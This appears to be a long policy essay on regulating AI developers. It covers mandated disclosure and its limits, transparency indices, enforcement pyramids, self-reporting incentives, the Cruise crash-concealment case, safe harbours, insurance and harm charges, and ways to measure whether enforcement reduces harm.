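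A surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away high-risk patients, without operating any better. Suppose a surgeon has 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. The overall rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2%, and ten people who may have needed the operation do not get it. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are should remove this advantage, but surgeons know things about their patients that the formula leaves out. In a survey of Pennsylvania heart specialists, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Yet most of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said the published figures had little or no influence on their referrals.

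If a chatbot developer had to publish the share of its users who were in distress, it could close the accounts of people who seemed depressed, or give them a telephone number to call and end the conversation. The figure would improve even if those people were worse off. The published rate should therefore cover everyone who started using the product, including those who left or whom the developer removed.

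### The case against disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that mandated disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and ordinary people have to find, read, understand and use them. People also face too many disclosures to give each one proper attention, even if it is short. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

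One or two people in a thousand reading the terms is too few to make a company improve them for everyone. Defenders of disclosure often argue that a few careful readers are enough, because the company cannot tell who reads the terms and so has to improve them for all. Journalists and campaigners can read on behalf of others, as happened with Scorecard, but somebody has to keep paying them.

Brett concludes more specifically that disclosure changes firms' behaviour mainly when it opens a legal route to action. Shoppers learned little from the warnings required by California's Proposition 65, but companies removed listed chemicals from their products, partly because anyone could sue over a missing warning. State officials also pressed companies to go further, and other laws used California's list of chemicals. Brett warns that a weak disclosure law can do harm by making politicians and the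 public think they have dealt with a problem.

Her evidence for the legal route is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of laws that impose burdens beyond publishing data. The water reports don't fit her theory well, because violations appear to have fallen substantially even though the reports carried no penalty for bad results and created no new right to sue.

Other replies question the sceptics' test. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* distinguishes between helping people choose among existing products and making companies improve those products. A disclosure that confuses buyers may still lead companies to improve, as the water reports seem to have done. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that some people support disclosure because they think individuals are entitled to the information, whatever they do with it. On that view, an unread report has not failed. This is a reasonable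 argument for telling job applicants that software scored them, but it gives no reason to expect that telling them will make the software fairer.

Disclosure is losing political support even in finance, where professional analysts read the reports and prices respond quickly. In May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and repealing its two-year-old climate disclosure rules. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) defends disclosure and attributes some of the backlash to misconceptions about its costs and benefits.

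### What AI developers publish about effects after release

When a large AI developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, its safeguards, and the tests that staff and outsiders ran. California's SB 53 requires a version of this document, which must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But a report published at release cannot describe how the model later affected its users, and SB 53 does not require a follow-up report on those effects.

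*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what companies publish. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each disclosed. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies' average score was about 41 out of 100.

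The average had been 58 the year before, but the researchers replaced 55 of the questions, kept only nine unchanged, and added companies that disclose very little, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. A better sign of declining interest is that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

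Three groups of questions concern what happens after release.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

A company could get a perfect score for impact and still reveal little about harm. The seven questions in that group cover which products use the model, how many people use them, who the business and government customers are, and whether the company has assessed the benefits, but not whether anyone was hurt. The monitoring questions cover security and misuse incidents, but a chatbot can make people lonelier without either occurring. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about effects on mental health, for which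 the Index has no question. A law that copied the Index would therefore produce better information about customers than about people who were harmed.

No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, so outsiders who count harms usually can't work out how often they occur relative to use. Some companies don't have the figures themselves. IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, say their customers don't report how much they use the models.

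Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher overall and took the top three places. The researchers suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks for evidence, and IBM uses its openness as a selling point. The action cycle works here because the buyer reads the information, understands it and can go elsewhere. Selling to businesses does not guarantee openness, though, since Amazon, which the researchers also class as a business seller, scored only 39.

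In a separate review, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, examined more than 150 documents from 13 developers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report sexual images of children, for example, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. Partnership on AI also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information to officials in private, as happens under the confidentiality rules for incident reports.

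Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that these researchers study bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously than developers do, and that developers' own reporting on bias has declined. But only developers can reliably provide some facts, including how much labour content moderation takes. In interviews, people said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or the law requires them.

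### Whether anyone can collect and check the figures

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) raises three objections to mandatory disclosure for AI. Daniel Ho, who re-examined the restaurant grades, co-wrote the paper.

The information may be impossible to collect, sometimes because experts disagree about what to measure. Suppose 50 of 100 younger job applicants are qualified and 30 of 100 older ones are. Hiring software that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. A developer told to "disclose bias" could report either a perfect score or a large gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. Lawmakers can solve part of this problem by specifying the measure, as the regulator would for the loneliness studies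 described earlier, but they then have to choose between conflicting ideas of fairness.

Even if developers can collect the data, the government may not have enough experts to verify it, and outsiders may not be able to tell who has complied. New York City's law on hiring software has the second problem. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to publish an independent audit showing how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnicity. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The law lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to count, so outsiders could not tell whether the other 373 had broken it. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software.

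The third objection is that disclosure may defeat its own purpose, do nothing or burden some companies too heavily. The surgeons are an example of disclosure defeating its purpose, as is Polinsky and Shavell's finding that a duty to publish can discourage research. Guha and colleagues still recommend reporting of adverse events so that officials can learn about new risks. Officials could then use those reports to decide which figures are worth publishing.

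### Choices for the drafter

The most important choice is who should read the disclosure, because different readers need different information.

| Reader | What the reader can do | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Switch to another product or use it less | One comparable figure when signing up |
| Employer or school buying software | Refuse to buy it, or demand changes | Error rates for people like its own applicants or pupils |
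| Investor | Sell shares or question the board | Figures that bear on future costs |
| Journalist or researcher | Compare companies and explain the results | Downloadable data and full methods |
| Injured person | Complain or sue | Evidence that connects the product with the harm |
| Regulator | Investigate or write a rule | Everything, including trade secrets |

A law that serves several of these readers should use separate documents, because a single one would probably be too long for users and too vague for researchers.

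The drafter also has to choose between raw reports and rates. Raw reports can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to count. Surgeons might have learned of faults in staplers, for example, if the FDA had published all its reports. But readers tend to rank products by their number of reports, which is unfair to popular products and to companies that encourage complaints. Rates allow a fair comparison if the regulator knows how much each product is used and adjusts for differences between users. A companion app for bereaved people will have lonelier users than a coding assistant, even if the app does nothing to make them lonelier.

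Small samples also make rankings misleading. Suppose ten chatbots are equally good, and 10% of each one's users are seriously lonely. If a regulator surveys 1,000 users of each, the best result will typically be about 8.5% and the worst about 11.5%, purely by chance. Newspapers would report that the worst chatbot had a third more lonely users than the best. With 100,000 users of each, the gap would shrink to about 0.3 percentage points. A regulator that cannot afford such a survey should publish broad bands, and put a chatbot in a worse band only when the difference is larger than chance would explain. One drawback of bands is that a restaurant with 95 points has little reason to improve, whereas one with 89 has a strong reason because one more point would move it up a band.

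Whether a regulator should name companies when it publishes its findings depends on where the information came from. Industry totals show lawmakers how large a problem is, but customers need names to avoid a particular developer. If a company volunteered an account of its own mistake, publishing its name would discourage further reports, so the regulator should remove the name, as NASA does for pilots. If the regulator chose the measure and an independent organisation collected the answers, the result does not depend on the company's candour, and the regulator can name it.

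Employers can make the most use of published figures about hiring software, because they can buy from another developer and may face lawsuits themselves. The developer should have to give them the software's selection and error rates before they sign a contract, and publish the same figures so that rejected applicants can find them. Users can do less with a figure for a chatbot's effect on loneliness, because they have no better chatbot to switch to if every popular one has the same small effect, and people who need one for work are unlikely to give it up. That figure would be more useful to a regulator, and to the developer's own staff, who might never have calculated it otherwise.

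## Attaching consequences and checking that they work

A regulator that knows how much harm a product does still has to get the developer to reduce that harm. The developer may do nothing if the regulator only asks, but may hide the next problem if the regulator fines it at once.

### The enforcement pyramid

Responsive regulation is enforcement that starts with persuasion and escalates or relaxes according to how the firm behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, which is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. For workplace safety or nursing homes, the levels might be:

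1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. a temporary shutdown or suspended licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The regulator moves up a level of enforcement when the firm refuses to cooperate and back down when it cooperates again. Without the upper levels, a firm can gain by stalling even if it must eventually comply, because delay postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more inspections, the firm no longer gains by stalling.

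Moderate penalties matter as much as the most severe ones. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can rarely use it, so broadcasters have little to fear. Suppose a shutdown would cost a firm $1 billion, but the regulator would order one in only one case in a thousand. The firm's expected loss is then $1 million, compared with $5 million from a $10 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time.

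Persuasion also helps regulators get information. Braithwaite saw mine safety managers take inspectors aside to describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, hoping the inspectors would insist. Staff tell inspectors less when the inspectors behave like prosecutors, but they also have little reason to confide in an agency that never punishes anyone. An AI developer's safety team might likewise tell a regulator about a hazard that management had refused to fix.

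Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and moves up to rules that firms write and the government enforces, then to ordinary regulation, and finally to regulation with automatic punishment. AI companies' voluntary commitments belong at the bottom, and companies have more reason to keep them if they expect the government to pass a law when the commitments fail.

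Regulators who cooperate closely with firms may start to serve the firms' interests. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the right to sue or prosecute when the regulator does not. Such groups could be especially useful for diffuse harm, because no individual victim is likely to complain if the regulator gives in to a firm.

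### Does escalation work?

The best evidence for escalation comes from air pollution. The EPA fines repeat offenders heavily and puts some on a list of high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, and estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the EPA stopped escalating but kept total fines the same. Without escalation, fines would have to rise by 519% to hold the damage constant. These figures come from a model, not an experiment, but they suggest that escalation prevents much more pollution damage for the same total fines.

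In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that mixtures of measures deterred it consistently, while most single measures did not. Braithwaite cites this finding in support of the pyramid, though a regulator can use several measures without following the pyramid's order.

Regulators seldom follow the theory closely. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how an agency had reacted to them during investigations, and found little sign that it had escalated in response to their behaviour. There was slight evidence that escalation, where it occurred, changed what firms did, but none that it changed their attitudes. *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it justified their professional autonomy.

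### Criticisms and replies

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main objections. One is that a regulator cannot start with persuasion when the first failure could be a catastrophe. This is right, so an AI regulator should start near the top of its scale of sanctions if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can start lower if a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier, as long as it sets a deadline, because the harm continues while the regulator and the developer talk.

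Starting with advice also wastes time on firms that will never respond to it. Braithwaite later accepted this in part, and proposed negotiating with firms that want to comply, deterring those that calculate whether complying is in their interest, and taking away the licences of those that are incompetent or irrational. The regulator then has to tell these types of firm apart, which is easier with a few large AI developers than with thousands of small deployers.

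Regulators may also send a firm conflicting messages. In Britain, the environment department, local councils and the police all shared responsibility for illegally dumped rubbish. An AI developer may deal with EU regulators, several American states and several federal agencies, and if one of them is patient with violations, threats from the others can lose their effect.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that the pyramid punishes defiance more than harm. A cooperative firm that has hurt many people may receive a lighter penalty than a stubborn firm that has committed a small breach. A regulator can reduce this problem by charging every firm for the harm it has done and using the pyramid only to make firms fix the cause. Discretion can also lead to favouritism, so officials need guidance and training, according to the review of research in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation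 (4)* (2020).

Critics expect public-interest groups to become shadow regulators, argue over whom they represent and cause deadlock. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, replies that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. A regulator could address both concerns by giving a group full access to information but no veto.

Persuasion works partly by telling a firm that it has done something wrong. In *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006), a study of how Australia enforced its law against cartels, the legal scholar Christine Parker argues that if politicians don't treat the offence as serious, firms find this message unfair, and large ones lobby to weaken the regulator. Most regulators then avoid conflict by enforcing the law softly. In Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect*, firms that saw Australia's competition regulator as both strong and fair complied better, but only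 a minority saw it that way.

An AI regulator could easily run into this problem with loneliness, since few people think of offering a popular chatbot as an offence. It would do better to start with an agreed measurement and a target than with an accusation.

Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that severe penalties are expensive to enforce. He proposes that weak governments escalate by enlisting others, such as campaigners and other businesses. A small AI regulator might similarly enlist cloud providers, app stores or the employers that buy hiring software.

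### When a firm will report itself

The pyramid applies only to problems that the regulator knows about. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Shavell and a fellow economist, Louis Kaplow, worked out when a firm will report its own violation. If p is the chance that the regulator would find out anyway, F is the fine in that case, and r is the fine for a firm that reports itself, the firm reports when

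r < p × F

If the chance of detection is 5% and the fine is $1 million, a firm that stays silent expects to pay $50,000, so the reduced fine for firms that report themselves has to be lower than that. This large discount barely weakens deterrence if the reduced fine is close to $50,000, because a firm that breaks the rule then expects to pay about the same whether or not it reports. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating firms that come forward.

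But a report can lead to lawsuits as well as a fine. Suppose the lawsuits cost the firm $200,000 whenever the event becomes known. Silence then costs 0.05 × ($1,000,000 + $200,000) = $60,000 on average, while reporting costs at least $200,000, even if the regulator waives the whole fine. Since no discount on the fine can make reporting cheaper than silence, the regulator has to make silence more expensive or reporting cheaper in some other way.

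| Change | Cost of reporting, with the fine waived | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Raise the chance of detection to 20% | $200,000 | $240,000 |
| Raise the fine for silence to $5 million | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Protect the report, so that legal costs after reporting fall to $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

For diffuse harm, lawsuits are less of an obstacle because few people sue, but detection is much less likely. With a 0.1% chance of detection and the same $1 million fine, r would have to be under $1,000. Studies and audits that raise the chance of detection would therefore do more than a generous discount.

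The formula also assumes that the firm knows what happened. A developer that never searches its logs has nothing to report.

### What the EPA's audit policy achieved

Since 1995 the EPA has had a standing policy of reducing penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, unlike its one-off amnesty for chemical studies. If a company meets nine conditions, the EPA waives the whole part of the penalty that reflects the gravity of the violation, but it can still collect what the company saved by breaking the law. The conditions include finding the violation voluntarily, reporting it promptly, usually within 21 days, correcting it and preventing a recurrence. The agency also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution and does not routinely ask for audit reports, according to the text of the policy.

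A company that meets every condition except looking for violations systematically gets 75% off the gravity-based part of its EPA penalty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. If that part is $1 million, a company that reports itself would still owe $250,000 of it, so it would gain by reporting only if it had more than a 25% chance of getting caught.

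Collecting the savings stops companies from breaking the law for profit and confessing later. But it can discourage reports. Suppose a company saved $400,000 by not installing a filter and would owe a further $1 million for the gravity of the violation if the EPA caught it. With a 5% chance of detection, the company would pay $70,000 on average if it stayed silent, compared with $400,000 if it reported the violation.

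Companies used the policy at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA figure quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Violations that cause serious actual harm do not qualify, as National Law Review notes. The EPA refused a discount because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times, including one case involving an employee's death and another involving an evacuation. The small number could mean that serious violations are rare, or that the companies responsible do not disclose them. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor, which is what the formula predicts when serious ones lead to lawsuits.

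The threat of detection seems to matter too. According to Bright Law's *Self-policing regulation*, *Coerced Confessions*, a study of the EPA's programme, found that companies were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement and if they received immunity.

In the 1990s, many American states wanted to rely more on cooperation and less on inspections, and some gave companies immunity or kept the companies' audits secret. *Competing Visions* (Rechtschaffen, 2000) reviewed the evidence and concluded that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. Federal auditors found that more than a third of New Mexico's major sources of air pollution had gone seven years without an inspection, and a company that is unlikely to be inspected gains little from immunity.

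### Safe harbours for AI

A safe harbour is a promise to reduce or waive the penalty for those who report, if they meet stated conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses a broader version for AI agents, in which developers would be immune from liability if they took measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

Such immunity would remove the $200,000 in legal costs, so developers would have much less reason to hide harm. But victims would lose their compensation, and a developer that had passed its audit would pay nothing for the harm it caused. Kaplow and Shavell's discount, by contrast, leaves the developer's expected penalty almost unchanged.

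GovAI's suggestion of safe harbours for early and candid reports is closer to the formula, because the developer has to reveal something to get the benefit. A law could make these terms:

- The regulator waives the punitive part of the fine but collects whatever the developer gained by delaying a fix.
- The developer fixes the cause by a fixed date.
- Victims can still claim compensation and obtain the underlying logs, but cannot use the report itself as evidence.
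- A developer loses the discount if it leaves out important facts or the same failure happens again.

These terms would not remove all the legal risk of reporting, because a report may still alert people who then sue. So the regulator would also need random audits, a heavy penalty for concealment, or both. Employees who report would need separate protection, as pilots have.

### What happened when Cruise left out the worst part

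In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving. It named more than 100 companies and covered both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. If the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before a serious crash, the company had to report the crash within one day and send an update within ten days, whoever was at fault.

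On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise staff did not mention the dragging at those meetings. They played a video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the end. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

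| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| Early November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change the software |
| November and December 2023 | The chief executive resigns, and Cruise dismisses nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | A California commission penalises Cruise $112,500 |
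| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report in more detail for at least two years |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt far more, because the company could no longer run its driverless service in its home city. GM blamed cost and competition when it withdrew, so the concealment may not have been decisive, but it delayed Cruise and lost the company regulators' trust.

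The DMV could act quickly because it had a middle option. It stopped Cruise from running cars without anyone inside but still let it test them with a safety driver. The DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency, though Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the whole video. If regulators share what they hear, a company is less likely to get away with an incomplete account.

Cruise also learned from the crash, and its recall changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. An honest report might have led to the same repair without the criminal case, especially since a human driver had caused the first collision.

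NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report self-driving car crashes that cause no injury and under $1,000 of damage, or driver-assistance crashes where the only sign of severity is that a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline would have made little difference in the Cruise case, where the problem was what the company left out. A more lasting weakness is that the order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the reports can't be used on their own to calculate a crash rate.

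### A pyramid for AI developers

Regulators already have powers over general-purpose AI that could fill most levels of an enforcement pyramid, but these powers belong to different governments and cover different companies and harms.

| Level | Powers in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The EU's AI Office can hold talks with developers | A deadline for fixing the fault under US state laws |
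| Demand for information | The AI Office can require documents and access to models; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel documents and testimony | A routine US power to order new studies of harm |
| Outside audit | Six large companies have promised the White House to hire auditors; Illinois will require audits from 2028 | Auditors whom the regulator chooses |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million in New York, then $3 million; in the EU, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | US fines that grow with the company or the harm |
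| Order to change or restrict a product | The EU can order this; the FTC usually needs a settlement or a legal case | A quick US power to restrict one feature |
| Withdrawal | The EU can order it; the US has used export controls | A US law that says when to do it |

The FTC is the American agency best placed to ask about diffuse harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure the effects of companion chatbots on children. It can demand this information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. But the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

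State fines are small. Even the smallest developer that California can fine would earn back a $1 million fine in less than a day. The maximum EU fine could do a developer serious financial harm, but the AI Office has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

The audits have a different weakness, which is that the companies hire their own auditors. The six companies must do so by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). An auditor who wants a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors for a randomly chosen group of factories were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that pollution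 was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

The US government can force a company to withdraw an AI model, but only through laws written for other purposes. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. This shows that the threat is real, but companies cannot easily avoid it if they don't know what triggers it.

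The most useful addition would be a limited restriction like the one California used against Cruise. A regulator that found that a chatbot feature made people lonelier could first give the developer 60 days to propose a fix and a trial to test it. If the developer refused, the regulator could send in an auditor, then impose a fine, and then bar the feature for new users. It would need to consider withdrawing the whole product only if all of this failed. Under current US law, the regulator might not be able to act at all, because none of the state AI laws covers loneliness. If it could act, it would have to jump from a small fine to an export ban.

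### Whom to penalise

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds an AI system and a deployer that adapts it. Each pays to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In this setting, a weak safety rule on the deployer alone can make the product less safe, because the developer can leave the safety work to the deployer.

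In a simplified example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Deployer must ensure a total of 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must add 1.2, and deployer must ensure a total of 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

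With the weak rule, the developer saves money by doing nothing, since the deployer has to reach 1.8 anyway. With a rule on both, each can rely on the other to do more, and both earn more than they would without a rule. Real companies may not gain from regulation in this way, because the model assumes that safer products bring in more revenue. But the first result is a good reason not to put all the penalties for biased hiring software on employers.

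### Insurance and charges for measured harm

Compulsory insurance would ensure that developers could pay for large harms, and premiums based on risk would give them a reason to be careful. Insurers can also inspect companies and demand changes. But a harm that nobody claims for costs the insurer nothing and does not raise the premium, so insurance works much better for deaths linked to chatbots than for loneliness. Few insurers may be willing to offer this cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

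Haykel also considers no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States compensates people injured by vaccines this way, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. However, a manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer still pays the same tax. An AI fund could avoid this by collecting more from developers whose systems lead to more successful claims, though it still wouldn't compensate people who never realise they have a claim.

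A charge on measured harm doesn't depend on anyone bringing a claim. Under the assumptions used earlier, a chatbot that raises loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations pushes about 187,000 of its 10 million users past a serious level of loneliness. At $100 a year for each of them, the developer would owe $18.7 million a year. Halving the effect would reduce the charge to about $9.1 million, so the developer would gain from any remedy that achieved this for less than $9.6 million a year. The regulator would not have to prove negligence or choose the remedy.

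The bill can only be as accurate as the measurement behind it. A trial with 3,100 people could easily put the effect anywhere between 0.03 and 0.17 standard deviations, so the bill could be anywhere from about $5 million to $33 million. With 29,400 people, the range would narrow to about $14 million to $23 million. A regulator could average the results over several years so that one unlucky sample did not ruin a small developer. The legislature would still have to decide what dollar value to put on the harm of a year of serious loneliness, and companies would dispute the figure.

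A charge also gives a developer a reason to want its most vulnerable users to leave, so the regulator should keep counting people who leave, as it would for a published rate.

### Checking that the loop works

A regulator can collect reports and fines for years without knowing whether it has reduced any harm. Baldwin and Black argue that regulators have to respond to their own performance as well as to firms' behaviour. British officials enforcing sea fishing limits relied heavily on crews' reports of their own catches and could not tell how many violations they had missed. Four measures would help an AI regulator avoid this problem, although developers can manipulate all of them.

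The time from the first signal to a fix shows whether information reaches someone who can act. Developers can make this time look shorter by starting the clock when they discover the fault, which would cut the 81 days in the false police tip case to 9. They can also keep difficult faults out of the average by leaving them open. If a developer fixes nine faults in 10 days each and leaves a tenth open for 300 days, its average for completed repairs is still 10 days. The regulator should start the clock at the event or the first complaint, and publish the age of every open case.

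A fast fix may also be too narrow. Haykel recounts that in 2021 an Amazon Alexa device told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Amazon quickly blocked similar answers, but a list of blocked answers does not stop a device from suggesting a different dangerous game. Repeat events show whether a repair dealt with the cause. A developer can hide them by labeling each one differently, so an outsider should decide which events to group together.

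Rare failures need a different test. Cruise estimated that, before its repair, a crash like the one in San Francisco might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, if the repair did nothing, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without another such crash. A regulator learns more by recreating the conditions in a simulator. For chatbots, the regulator should repeat the test on every new model, because a fault can return.

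A regulator can track the share of reports that lead to a change to find systems that collect reports without acting on them. But a developer can raise this share by adding a line to a warning label after every report or by discouraging people from reporting small problems. The regulator should therefore count only changes that someone has tested, and read a sample of the reports that led to no change. It should not aim for 100%, since many honest reports describe problems that do not need a change.

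Audits for unreported events show how much the other three measures miss. Suppose a developer runs a million tests of its agents each year, and an auditor reads the logs of 20,000 chosen at random. The auditor finds 40 events that the developer should have reported, but the developer reported only 10 of them. That suggests about 2,000 such events a year and a reporting rate of about 25%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 41%.

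The same audit deters concealment. If a developer hides one event, the auditor has only a 2% chance of reading the relevant log, but if it hides 100, the auditor has an 87% chance of reading at least one of the relevant logs. The developer can defeat the audit by deleting logs or by recording too little for anyone to recognise an event. To check for this, the regulator can plant a few harmless test events and see whether they appear in the logs and reports. Under a penalty default, the regulator would also count any missing log that the law requires as an unreported event unless the developer proves otherwise.
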